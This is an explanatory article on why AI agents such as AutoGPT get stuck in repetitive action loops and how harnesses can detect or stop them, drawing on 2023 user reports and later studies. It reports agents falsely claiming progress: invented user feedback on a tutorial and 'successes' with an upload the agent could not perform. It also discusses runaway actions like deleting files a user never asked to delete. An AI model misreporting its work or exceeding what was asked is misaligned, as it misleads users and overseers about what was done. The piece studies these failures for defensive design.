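# AI agents stuck in action loops, and when a person should step in

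## How AutoGPT worked and why it became known for loops

An AI agent is a language model run repeatedly by a program that carries out the actions the model chooses and feeds the results back to it. People give an agent a goal in ordinary language, such as fixing a software fault or comparing prices across a dozen websites, and leave it to work out the steps. Agents are hard to leave unattended because they can fail in two ways. An agent may repeat the same steps, such as creating a file, analysing it, deleting it and creating it again, while the bill grows. It may also do something harmful that nobody asked for while working towards its goal. Whoever runs an agent has to decide beforehand when software should stop it and when a person should step in.

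AutoGPT, an open-source program released in the spring of 2023, made the problem of agents getting stuck in loops widely known. It is also a convenient example for learning how agents work, because its design was simple and its users publicly analyzed it in detail.

### From a language model to an agent

A language model on its own only produces text, so if it writes "delete the file", no file is deleted. To turn the model into an agent, a programmer writes an ordinary program around it, called the *harness*, which passes text to the model, executes its actions and can refuse or stop them.

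The harness sends the model a text (the prompt) that contains the goal, a list of permitted commands and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs a command and the details needed to run it, such as a web search and its search terms. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the record and sends the whole prompt again, and the model outputs the next command. One round of model output, action and result is a *step*.

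The model retains nothing between calls, so the text it receives has to include whatever it needs to know about earlier steps. The *context window* is the most text the model can take into account at one step. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a thousand tokens are roughly 750 English words. Once the record of earlier steps outgrows the window, the harness has to leave something out.

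Working for the investment firm Sequoia, Chen spent an afternoon in 2023 reading the source code of several popular agents. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* describes AutoGPT as essentially a thin layer of prompting around a repeated call to the model. The harness sent the model the user's directive, the commands and as much history as the token limit allowed. The model returned its reasoning and the next command in JSON, a text format that other programs can read reliably.

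### The prompt, the commands and the memory

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the game and software company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT (then spelled Auto-GPT) on 30 March 2023, according to Belcic's IBM explainer, *What is AutoGPT?*. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and used the cheaper GPT-3.5 for lesser jobs. Developers star projects they like on GitHub, which hosts most open-source code, and AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on 21 April, three weeks after its release, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*.

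The user gave the agent a name, a role and some goals. The default goals in *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), a copy of the text from mid-April, include developing and managing multiple businesses autonomously. The harness placed the goals inside a fixed text, which a developer analyzed on OpenAI's forum in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*. The fixed text began with an instruction to make decisions independently, without seeking the user's help. Four constraints followed. One read, in full, "No user assistance", and another limited the model to the listed commands. The other two concerned memory. The model had a short-term memory of about 4,000 words and should save important information to files immediately, and if it was unsure how it had done something before, it should think about similar events.

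The version on the forum listed twenty commands. Some only gathered information, such as searching Google or reading a web page. Four were for writing, reading, appending to and deleting files. The model could also run a Python program, start further agents on GPT-3.5, post a tweet, do nothing, or declare the task complete and shut down. No command let it ask the user a question. The same developer's replacement for the prompt added an "ask" command, which did this and waited for the reply.

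A short section on performance included instructions for the model to criticise itself constantly and to remember that "Every command has a cost, so be smart and efficient". This was advice rather than a cap, and the harness did not enforce it. The reply format also had a slot for self-criticism, along with slots for a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan and the command.

The forum post follows one run, with the goal of writing a short story about flowers. The developer who wrote it did the harness's job by hand, pasting prompts into GPT-4 through the night, which gives a fair idea of how little the harness does. In the first step, the model planned a story and asked for a search on flowers and their meanings. The search returned a list of roses (white for purity, yellow for jealousy and so on), which was added to the model's prompt. The model then asked to start a second agent, the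 "Idea Generator". The developer found that the harness did not pass the list to the new agent, which would have to work without it unless the first model happened to copy it across.

Later, with eight story ideas and their ratings already in the prompt, the model wrote a whole program to pick the highest-rated idea. At other times, it chose to do nothing at the same point. The developer saw no use for the extra agents, because the first model could have made any decision that the model they called could make. He removed them, which roughly halved the number of model calls.

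AutoGPT kept its memory partly in files and partly in a store of past steps. After each step, the harness saved the model's reply and the result of the command to the store. At the next step, it retrieved entries that seemed relevant and put them into the prompt along with the recent conversation. As far as the forum's developer could tell, this made each reply appear twice, which took up room in the small context window that other history could have used. The April instructions in Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* state that the program wiped the store every time it started, unless it used one of the optional databases.

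### Approval at each step, and continuous mode

By default, AutoGPT asked for permission before running commands. At each step it printed the model's thoughts, reasoning, plan and criticism, then the command it was about to run, and waited for the user. The user could type "y" to authorise that command, "y -N" to authorise the next N commands, or "n" to exit. The user could also type a comment, which AutoGPT included in the next prompt.

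With the first answer, the user controlled every action but had to stay there to approve each one. With the second, the user approved the next N commands at once, before seeing any of them.

If a user started AutoGPT in *continuous mode*, with the option "--continuous", the agent ran each command as soon as the model produced it, without asking the user first. The developers marked the mode's heading with a skull, called it "NOT recommended", and warned that it "may cause your AI to run forever" or carry out actions the user would not usually authorise. Users ended such a run by pressing Ctrl+C, the standard keyboard shortcut for interrupting a program.

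A later edition of the user guide from AutoGPT also lists "--continuous-limit", an option that sets how many times the program will run in continuous mode. Something of the kind was around early on: in April 2023 Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* described both a mode that ran for N steps and one that ran forever, and judged them "very likely to go wrong", so that somebody had to watch them closely. That rather defeats the purpose of a mode for running without a person. (How to set a cap of this kind is the subject of "Setting limits that end a run".)

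According to the later guide, the agent could also read and write files only inside its own workspace folder unless the user turned this limit off, and the user could disable individual commands by name. In April 2023 the developers also recommended using a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, for tasks with high security requirements. Under their disclaimer, the user accepted the risk of data loss and system failure.

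### What users found in April 2023

The software was free, but each call to OpenAI's model was not, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, worked out what that could come to. GPT-4 with a window of 8,000 tokens cost $0.03 per thousand tokens of prompt and $0.06 per thousand tokens of output. Suppose each step fills the window, with 80 per cent of it prompt and 20 per cent output:

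- prompt: 6,400 tokens at $0.03 per thousand, or $0.192
- output: 1,600 tokens at $0.06 per thousand, or $0.096
- one step: $0.288
- a small task of 50 steps: $14.40

This is closer to a maximum than an average, because the first steps of a run have little history to send, and a reply of 1,600 tokens would be several times longer than most of those printed in the flower run. Xiao also gives no data to support the figure of 50 steps. Avram Piltch, who tested the program for Tom's Hardware that month, thought a single request might cost less than a penny. The two estimates are for different conditions, and Piltch does not say which model or prompt length his is based on.

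Xiao also complained that users had to pay again for work AutoGPT had already done, which is a problem at any price. If AutoGPT spent $14.40 finding a recipe for Christmas dinner, the user had to pay the full amount again for Thanksgiving, because the program could not save the chain of actions as a procedure and rerun it with one word changed.

The recipe run finished, but Xiao wrote that many users found the program frequently got stuck in a loop, and he pointed to tweets about runs that were still looping after a whole night. He estimated that one GPT-4 call took about ten seconds and cost $0.288. At that rate, a program looping for eight hours would make up to 2,880 calls and cost about $830. Xiao reports no such bill, and a real run would also spend time executing commands, but the estimate explains why the developers told people to set spending limits on their OpenAI accounts. He blamed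 the loops on the narrow set of commands and on GPT-4's weakness at breaking a problem into parts, which is one of several possible explanations (see "Tracing a loop of creating, analysing and deleting files").

Piltch's review is the more useful record because he watched particular runs from start to finish. In his best session, he told an agent to build a three-page website for a fictional design company. He listed the pages as goals, asked for them as HTML files, and added a final goal telling the agent to stop. He remarked that he should not have had to add it, but he had seen how long these runs could go on. The agent stopped after about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. The pages were poor. Piltch had specified a privacy policy under which the company collected no user data, but the finished policy listed names, addresses and browsing behaviour as data the company would collect.

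Making "stop" a goal is understandable, but it still leaves stopping up to the model. The harness runs until the model outputs the command that marks the task as finished, so it will keep running if the model mistakenly treats finished work as unfinished.

In another session, Piltch asked for a Windows tutorial. The model wrote a draft and proposed testing it on a sample group of users, and Piltch gave permission. About ten seconds later, the model wrote that the tutorial now reflected the feedback received, although there had been no users and the text had barely changed. During the website run, the model proposed uploading the pages to a server, though it had no login and, as far as Piltch knew, no command for doing so. Soon afterwards it was writing about its "successes" with the transfer. Neither episode was a loop, but both bear on loops because they put false reports of progress into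 the record that the harness sends back at each step, which is the model's only evidence of how far the work has got.

Piltch concluded that the biggest problem with such agents was that they asked no follow-up questions and gave the user no chance to adjust them midway. He was right about the questions, which the prompt all but ruled out. But he overstated the second point, at least for AutoGPT in its default mode, where the user could type a correction at any step but had to notice without being told that one was needed.

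He also tried BabyAGI, a similar but much smaller program by the investor Yohei Nakajima that came out within days of AutoGPT. It did not ask permission for its steps. When Piltch told it to write five Windows tutorials, it wrote the first on its list, then replaced the list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. It continued until he pressed Ctrl+C. According to Fortune, Nakajima's original version did not execute its responses, so a loop like this would waste money but do little else.

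One case from the same month looks like a loop, but the repetition was in the text of a single reply, not in whole steps as in the overnight runs Xiao described. In *While puting AutoGPT's Master prompt in ChatGPT response generation goes infinitely*, a forum user describes pasting the AutoGPT prompt straight into ChatGPT with a request for tennis strings. Instead of one command, the model produced the same Google search over and over in a reply that did not end. No harness was attached, so nobody ran the searches, and the model never saw a result that might have led it to move on.

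Some writers considered the loops a minor problem. In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the program tended to get distracted, confused or caught in a loop, and that it had so far accomplished almost nothing. But he wrote that the need to watch it for loops was "easy enough to fix". Chen also thought that a loop "should be easy to detect". Both were guessing, and neither they nor the reviewers counted how many runs looped, or after how many steps. The evidence from 2023 therefore shows that looping was a common complaint, but not how often it happened.

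### The project since then

A mirror of the AutoGPT code shows that on 20 September 2024 the developers reorganised the project around a new product, the AutoGPT Platform, and moved the original program, the one known for loops, into a folder named "classic". The AutoGPT notes on that folder describe the original as an unsupported experiment that has finished its first phase of research, and direct anyone who wants a working tool to the Platform.

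The Platform differs from the early AutoGPT. VIPS's *AutoGPT*, a catalogue entry from April 2026, describes it as software for building automations with little code. In its starter example, the user connects three blocks, one for input, one for a language model and one that writes a file, and presses Run, so a person has set the order of steps before the model produces any text. The complaints of April 2023 therefore concern GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 inside one early harness, and they don't show how often agents loop in 2026. However, any agent still runs on the same basic cycle.

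### Repeating without result, and going beyond what was wanted

That cycle is itself a loop, but repetition alone isn't a fault. An agent that reads forty files one after another repeats itself but makes progress. An *action loop* here means a sequence of steps that returns to an earlier situation and repeats without progress towards the goal, as when BabyAGI rewrote its list and started again at the first tutorial.

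According to the warning on continuous mode, the agent might run forever or carry out actions its user would not have authorised. A *runaway action* is one or more actions that go beyond what the user wanted and continue or take effect before anyone stops them. It need not involve repetition. AutoGPT had commands for deleting files and posting tweets, and either could do damage in the first step of a run that then finished on time and within budget.

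A safeguard against loops may do little to prevent destructive actions, and vice versa. A fifty-step limit will end a loop, but it won't prevent the agent from deleting a file at the third step. Asking a person to approve each command could save the file, if the person reads the request. Approval works less well against loops, because each command looks reasonable on its own and only the sequence is wrong. Both problems can occur in one run. An agent that keeps creating, analysing and deleting the same files wastes only money in most rounds, but it may eventually delete the user's only copy of a file.

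## Tracing a loop of creating, analysing and deleting files

The run in the table below is invented. A user asks an agent for "a good report on the office's energy use" and supplies the figures. The agent starts with an empty work folder and three commands. It can write a draft, analyse the draft (which saves the comments in a second file) or delete everything in the folder. To keep the example small, the harness puts only the goal, the list of files and the last two steps into each prompt. Real harnesses keep far more before they have to leave anything out.

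| Step | What the prompt contains | Action | Why it looks reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal, an empty folder | Write a two-page draft | There is no report yet |
| 2 | The new two-page draft | Analyse it and save the comments | The user wants a good report, and nobody has checked this one |
| 3 | The draft and the comment "too thin, lacks detail" | Delete both files | The fault runs through every section, so a clean start seems easier than patching |
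| 4 | An empty folder, "too thin, lacks detail", the deletion | Write a ten-page draft | There is no report, and the last one lacked detail |
| 5 | The deletion, the new ten-page draft | Analyse it and save the comments | Nobody has checked this draft |
| 6 | The draft and the comment "too long, main point buried" | Delete both files | Cutting ten pages down looks harder than starting again |
| 7 | An empty folder, "too long, main point buried", the deletion | Write a two-page draft | There is no report, and the last one was too long |
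| 8 | The deletion, the new two-page draft | Analyse it and save the comments | Nobody has checked this draft |
| 9 | The draft and the comment "too thin, lacks detail" | Delete both files | The fault runs through every section |

The run goes wrong at step 7. By then the comment from step 2, that two pages were too thin, is no longer in the prompt, and the model writes two pages again. After step 9 the prompt is the same as it was after step 3, so unless the model chooses differently, it will write ten pages at step 10. The agent has also deleted three drafts, any of which the user might have accepted.

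The list of commands alone shows none of this. Someone who wants to know why an agent is looping needs a log that includes the prompt at each step, because the reason for a bad action is often something missing from the prompt.

### When a sequence of steps is a cycle

*TIDE* (2026), which presents a method for measuring how agents improve or stagnate during a run, has a formal definition of a cycle. Let *s* stand for the state of the environment and *a* for an action. A cycle is a path

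l_ij = [s_i, a_i, …, a_(j−1), s_j], where i < j and s_i = s_j,

and no two of the states from s_i to s_(j−1) are the same. In words, the actions leave a state and return to it, without passing through any other state twice on the way.

In the invented run, the state is the content of the folder:

- s_0: empty
- s_1: the draft
- s_2: the draft and the comments
- s_3: empty again, so s_3 = s_0

The three states before the return all differ, so creating, analysing and deleting meet the definition of a cycle, with i = 0 and j = 3. Steps 4 to 6 and steps 7 to 9 are also cycles.

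The three steps count as a cycle only because the analysis saves a file. If it only returned its comments to the model, the folder would be the same before and after step 2. *TIDE* treats a single action that leaves the state unchanged as a cycle of its own, and its definition rules out any path that contains a smaller cycle, so the three-step path would no longer qualify. A detector based on this definition needs a rule for actions that only read, or it will flag every harmless file read and miss the larger cycle around it.

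*TIDE* counts a cycle as a loop only if the agent repeats it immediately, with the same states and the same actions, because people also throw away a bad first draft and write a better one. Its Loop Ratio is the share of all actions spent on such repeats. If the agent had written the same draft and the same comments every time, steps 4 to 9 would be redundant, and the Loop Ratio would be six actions out of nine (67 per cent).

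The Loop Ratio for the run in the table, however, is zero, because the ten-page draft differs from the two-page one and so no cycle matches the one just before it. In its text environments, *TIDE* treated states and actions as the same only if their text matched exactly. This works for a board game but will miss many loops in writing and programming, where each new version of a file can differ by a few words.

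*TIDE* measured the Loop Ratio of 17 models in five simulated environments: stacking blocks (BlocksWorld), crossing a grid with holes in it (FrozenLake), Sudoku, household tasks described in text (AlfWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). These are the results for six of the models, in per cent of actions:

| Environment | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
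|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 51.0 | 15.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FrozenLake | 63.3 | 32.0 | 37.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Sudoku | 15.7 | 22.5 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| AlfWorld | 10.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WebShop | 17.5 | 36.7 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper concludes that larger models loop less, and most of the table supports this. The largest models hardly loop at all, but the larger Qwen3 model did slightly worse than the smaller one in FrozenLake. Training a model to reason at length before it acts does not reliably prevent looping either. In the online shop, Phi-4 had a ratio of 2.6 per cent, and its reasoning version had 35.7 per cent.

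The ratios are not near zero for every kind of work. *TIDE* also applied its measure to existing recordings of agents that operate a computer or phone through the screen, treating two almost identical screenshots as the same state. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 1.4 per cent on one set of desktop tasks and 21.6 per cent on another. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built for such work, reached 44.8 per cent on Android phones. In the set of desktop tasks that *TIDE* examined most closely, clicks made up 31 to 57 per cent of the looping actions, depending on the agent. When a click misses its button, the screen doesn't change and the agent clicks again.

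### Six causes and how to recognise them in a log

The invented run has several causes at once, and each of them can keep an agent going in circles by itself. They need different remedies, so "the agent got stuck" is not much of a diagnosis. (Models also have a tendency of their own to repeat what is already in the prompt, which is the subject of "Why the model chooses the same action again".)

The user asked for a good report but didn't say what would count as one. The model could have handed in the draft at step 3, 6 or 9, but it had no test for whether the report was finished. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and large models on tasks in a computer terminal, calls this failure "unaware of termination", meaning that the agent keeps acting after it has succeeded or after success has become hopeless.

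Strong models also get stuck in loops. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,514 questions to answer from files, databases and the web. On a question about which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms, GPT-5.5 normally answered in five to seven calls with its full history available. When the harness replaced that history with a short working memory, rewritten after every step, GPT-5.5 recorded the same answer by its ninth call, then spent about 300 more actions "verifying" it. On one set of 492 questions, 42 per cent of its runs with the short memory reached 100 calls or more, and none did without it.

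The short memory set off these loops, though usually not by losing the answer. For GPT-5.5 and its predecessor GPT-5.4, 81 per cent of the repeated actions checked a value that was still in the memory. The agent seems to have lacked a rule for how much checking is enough. When this is the cause, the log shows a finished answer or file that appears early and doesn't change afterwards. The remedy is to have ordinary software test the draft, for instance by checking that the report exists, has the five sections the user listed and includes all twelve monthly figures, and to have the harness end the run when the draft passes. Such a test can establish that the report is ready for the user to judge, though not that it is good.

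Some goals have no end point, so there is nothing to test. In *AutoGPT stuck in brainstorming*, an early post on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that GPT-3.5, when asked to advertise a charity, repeated its research and brainstorming more than twenty times in a row. The plan began with researching similar charities, which is open-ended because there is always another charity to look up. The last step, "Continuously monitor and optimize the campaign's performance", could never be completed either, but the agent did not get that far.

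An agent with an open-ended goal typically keeps adding to one phase of the plan and never begins the next. The user can fix this by asking for something finite, such as the slogans of ten similar charities followed by five new ones. If the work is continual, a timer can start a new finite run every morning. An open-ended goal wastes the most in a harness that has no limits. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) explains that an agent's ordinary cycle can go on indefinitely if no cap on turns, time or money covers the path from an action's result back to the next action.

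Step 7 of the invented run went wrong because the record of an earlier attempt was gone. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this cause directly in *DeLoop*. They took 300 histories from runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tasks that require many tool calls. Each history stopped just before the model's next action. They made one version with the record of the latest completed call and its result, and one without, then sampled the next action eight times from each. The model repeated the call in 3.3 per cent of samples when the record was in the prompt and 48.8 per cent when it was not. The versions differed only in the record, so this is much better evidence of a cause than a count of failed runs.

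If this is the cause, the repetition starts soon after the harness summarises or cuts the history, and the prompt at that point lacks the earlier attempt. The obvious remedy is for the harness to keep a list of attempts and outcomes outside the summary and include it in every prompt. In the invented run, one line in that list ("two pages: too thin") would probably have been enough to change step 7.

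The same researchers found that such lists help less than one would hope. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 per cent of runs even with its full history, and in 57.3 per cent when the harness summarised the history at 4,096 tokens. When the summaries listed past actions, between 52.0 and 62.7 per cent of runs still looped. A model can have a record and not use it: in a quarter of the summarised runs, the model repeated a call that was still in its prompt word for word. The looping rates are high partly because Chen and colleagues count a run as looping if it repeats a single call and gets the same result, and partly because 4,096 tokens is only about 3,000 words.

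Many harnesses use a second model call to check the work of the first. If the checker always finds fault, the work never ends. In the invented run, the analysis step asked only what was wrong with each draft, so it always found something. Sourati and colleagues describe a real case with GPT-6 Astra. Working alone, the model took four calls to answer correctly whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. The researchers then split the job among a planner, several specialist agents and a verifier. The verifier would not accept a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as a measure of fraud, and after 41 calls the agents reported that nobody could determine the answer. On one set of questions, rejections of usable evidence led Astra's planner to give up on 15.5 per cent of tasks.

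The verifier was also a poor judge, despite its strictness. Across the strongest models in the study, verifiers approved 87 per cent of the wrong answers. The checker is the likely cause of a loop when the log shows that it has passed nothing in the whole run, or that its objections have switched from "too thin" to "too long" and back. The person who sets up the agent can test for this beforehand by giving the checker a report that somebody has already accepted. If the checker rejects that report, the checker is at fault. It then needs a fixed list of criteria, each of which a draft can meet, and a maximum number of revisions. The harness should also keep every draft, so that there is something to hand over when the revisions run out.

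The requirements behind "too thin" and "too long" also conflicted, so meeting one meant failing the other. The ten-page draft was detailed enough but too long, and the two-page draft was the reverse. Each action was a correct response to the latest complaint. The same can happen in programming if an agent is told to remove files that the program doesn't use and also to make a test pass that needs one of them. In a log, the run alternates between two states, and the agent cites a different requirement for each change. Counting each action separately can mislead here. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) notes that its count may register one alternating cycle as two separate onsets of repetition, one for each action.

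The remedy is to put both requirements into one test, such as two pages with the monthly figures in a table, so that a draft passes only if it meets both. If no draft can meet both, further attempts will not help, and the user has to choose between them.

The last cause is an error message that never changes. Suppose saving the draft fails and the harness returns only "write failed". The model tries again and gets the same two words, with no hint of what to do differently. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports this pattern in an agent that had to open a mechanical puzzle, the Lockbox, by moving its joints. A failed attempt left the puzzle unchanged, so the next prompt contained nothing new to suggest another move. The agent usually got out of the loop eventually, but often ran out of moves before solving the puzzle.

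Successful and failed runs differ more in how the agent responds to errors than in whether it encounters them. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, found that successful and failed runs received visible error signals at similar rates. Before recovery became impossible, 92 per cent of the successful runs responded to at least one of these signals, compared with 37 per cent of the failed ones. Once an error could no longer be repaired, the agents typically kept working.

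This is the easiest cause to spot, because the same command and error text repeat line after line. A clearer error message often fixes it, for example by naming the folder the agent may write to or the argument it left out. If the agent lacks a password or permission, a clearer message won't help, and the harness should stop retrying and refer the problem to a person.

A correct result can stall an agent in the same way. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server, received the coordinates and searched again without marking the server as visited. The search correctly returned the same coordinates three times. The loop might have ended if the result had included a note that a server stays on the list until the agent marks it.

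### How common loops are

Users still post complaints much like those of 2023. In *AI stuck in file-reading loop and fails to complete task*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes an agent that repeatedly read and searched files, used many tokens and stopped without changing a line. Cursor's support staff replied that they could reproduce the loop and called it "a known behavior" that the team was working on. They advised choosing a specific strong model, pointing the agent to particular files and splitting the task into smaller steps. They mentioned GPT-5 as an option, so the reply dates from August 2025 or later. Another thread on the same forum, *The auto mode these past two days seems like an idiot*, is closest to the invented run. Its author complains of an agent "cycling between deleting files and rebuilding them", but the post includes no log, so nobody can tell which cause produced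 the loop.

Such reports show that loops still happen in a current product, but they are weak evidence of how often, because people seldom write to a forum about runs that went well.

The usual source for figures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and Pan, 2025), which sorts the failures of systems with several cooperating agents into 14 types. In the October 2025 version, step repetition accounts for 15.7 per cent and failure to recognise the end of the task for 12.4 per cent. The 14 figures add up to 100 per cent, so they are shares of the failures that the researchers labelled, not of all runs. Loss of context makes up only 2.8 per cent, but this may understate its importance, because a run that repeats itself after losing its record could easily be labelled "step repetition".

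*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) sampled nearly 43,000 runs of a coding agent in everyday use by developers at Meta over five weeks. A language model read each run and flagged it as a loop if the agent repeated actions or reasoning with little or no progress. Typical signs were three or more similar tool calls in a row, or repeated edits to the same file. The model flagged 5.21 per cent of the runs. The researchers required at least 80 per cent of its flags to be correct, so up to a fifth of the flagged runs may not have been loops.

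The figure was 2.18 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.59 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5, the newer and larger model. The difference is statistically significant, but it doesn't prove that Opus is more prone to loops, since developers may have given it harder jobs. A few runs in a hundred is the most realistic estimate available for someone running a coding agent on a good model, though the models it is based on are now about a year old.

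Small models are more prone to loops. *CLI-Universe* (2026) used a language model to identify the main cause of each failed run on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. Repeated steps were the main cause in 0 to 7 per cent of failures for the leading models of mid-2026, and in 23 per cent for the paper's own 32-billion-parameter model. The leading models failed mostly because they didn't check their work or checked it too superficially.

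Chen and colleagues found that runs with loops were more likely to fail in all six models they compared. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48 per cent of the looping runs failed, against 12 per cent of the others. Some of that gap must come from task difficulty, since a hard task makes an agent more likely both to loop and to fail.

Many runs also repeat steps and succeed. *Stop Going in Circles* counted a step as repeated from the third time an agent took the same action in the same state. By that measure, 159 of 334 tasks contained repetition, and the agent still completed 24 of them. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which had agents investigate faults, repetition was actually more frequent in the successful runs of Gemini 3 Flash (71 per cent) than in the failed ones (59 per cent). Going back to look at something again can be part of a sound investigation, so a harness that stopped every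 run at the first repeated step would also stop runs that were about to succeed. ("Checking whether the agent is still making progress" deals with how software can tell the two apart.)

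## Why the model chooses the same action again

Better goals, fuller records and clearer error messages remove many loops, but not all. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B sometimes looped even with its full history in the prompt. Part of the explanation is how a language model chooses words from probabilities and what it didn't learn in training.

### Probabilities, greedy decoding and temperature

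A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The program that runs the model picks one token, adds it to the text and has the model compute the probabilities again. An agent's command is a sequence of these tokens, and the command's probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities.

The simplest way to pick is *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token. The alternative is to sample, which means drawing a token at random, so that one with a probability of 0.14 comes up in about 14 draws out of 100. The *temperature*, T, sets how random the draw is. It replaces each probability p_i with

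p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T).

At a temperature (T) of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and as T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal.

People often set the temperature to 0 so that an agent behaves the same way every time, but this also makes loops harder to leave. When a prompt recurs, as it did in the invented run, greedy decoding nearly always gives the same answer again, though tiny numerical differences can change a close choice. This explains why a loop continues, but not why the model first chose an action that led back to an earlier prompt.

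### An easy action that leads back

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) traces loops to errors in learning. Suppose a model learns from worked solutions that usually move forward but sometimes go back to restate the problem. Restating is easy to learn because it looks much the same in every solution, but the right way forward differs between problems. A model that can't tell the problems apart has to spread its probability over all the ways forward.

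An agent with a failing test could be in the same position, because the command to rerun the test is the same in every project, while the right edit is different each time.

Their Proposition 3.1 makes this exact. The training data contain n kinds of situation, all equally common. In situation i, the data show a hard action a_i with probability 1 − p and an easy action a_0 with probability p. The learner can't distinguish the situations, so it has to use a single set of probabilities, q_0 to q_n, for all of them. Training looks for the probabilities that make the data most likely, which means minimising

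ℓ = −p log q_0 − ((1 − p)/n) Σ log q_i (summed over the n hard actions)

while the probabilities add up to 1. At the minimum, p/q_0 and (1 − p)/(n·q_i) equal the same constant. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the constant must be 1 too, which gives

q_0 = p and q_i = (1 − p)/n.

If p = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy action keeps its probability of 0.30, and each hard action gets 0.70/5 = 0.14. Moving forward outnumbered going back by 70 to 30 in the data, but no single way forward is now as likely as going back. Under greedy decoding, the model therefore goes back. If that returns it to the same decision with the same probabilities, it keeps going back indefinitely.

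The model favors the easy action whenever n, the number of indistinguishable situations, is greater than (1 − p)/p, where p is the fraction of the time the data show the agent going back. That takes at least three such situations when p = 0.3 and ten when p = 0.1.

Sampling eventually gets the model out of the loop. Suppose T = 1, only one of the five hard actions is right, every other choice leads back to the same decision, and the probabilities stay the same on each visit. The model then picks the right action with probability 0.14, so it needs about 7 tries on average (1/0.14). A perfect learner would give the right action its full 0.70 and need about 1.4 (1/0.70).

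Pipis and colleagues call this mechanism "risk aversion", although their proof involves only a learner that cannot tell situations apart, not fear of failure. They tested it by training small networks to navigate an artificial map. The start led to a junction with five branches, one of which ended at the goal, and choosing that branch was the only hard decision. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3.

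With greedy decoding, the trained network shuttled between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5 per cent of tests, whereas guessing a branch would have succeeded in 20 per cent. On a map with shorter branches, where the choice was easier to learn, a network with 12 layers did not loop. One with two layers jumped back from the junction about 10 times per test, and one with a single layer about 53 times. A network can therefore loop because it is too small for the task.

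### Small errors that recur with the decision

A model can also loop when no choice is hard. In another version of the map, the training walks picked a branch at random on every visit and returned to the start from each dead end. The network only had to learn a probability of 0.2 for each branch, and it learned probabilities close to that.

The small errors would have done little harm if they had varied from visit to visit. But the branch with the highest probability was the same on 80 per cent of consecutive visits, and greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a loop. On average, the network entered its most-visited branch almost 12 times per test, and it found the goal in only 44 per cent of tests.

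The network can't only be copying its own earlier choice from the text, because the second most likely branch also stayed the same on 60 per cent of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never chose that branch. When the researchers changed the training walks so that branches already visited became slightly less likely, the network never revisited a branch and always found the goal.

On a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a wrong assumption, derived that the last digit had to be 0, noted the contradiction and started again from the same assumption. It repeated this cycle several more times. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports that in a substantial share of failed solutions to contest problems, the model resumed from a step it had already found to be wrong. This happened with both greedy decoding and sampling, though less often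 in larger models.

### How often models looped on contest mathematics

The maps show that the two mechanisms can produce loops, but not how often real models loop. To measure that, Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Anyone can download these models, which write out long workings before they answer. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures. The researchers counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times.

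These are the percentages of looping responses at temperature 0 for two groups of models, by number of parameters (the values that training adjusts):

| Models | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 76 | 49 | 37 |
| OpenThinker3 (1.5 and 7 billion) and its teacher, QwQ-32B | 30 | 10 | 4 |

The second row is the better evidence that errors in learning contribute to looping. The OpenThinker3 models learned from solutions that QwQ-32B had written. A model that had learned them perfectly would loop about as rarely as QwQ-32B, which looped in 4 per cent of responses, but the smallest OpenThinker3 model looped in 30 per cent.

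To find out what the student lacked, the researchers cut one of its solutions just before the final loop and had both models continue from there. With greedy decoding, the student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for an idea that would help solve the problem. GPT-5 found such an idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations and only one of the student's. The first mechanism predicts this result, though the test covered only one solution to one problem.

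Most of the models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 per cent of its responses to the hardest problems and 13 per cent of those to the easiest. The two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easier problems, because they often found the answer and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text". GPT-5.5 similarly kept verifying an answer it had already recorded.

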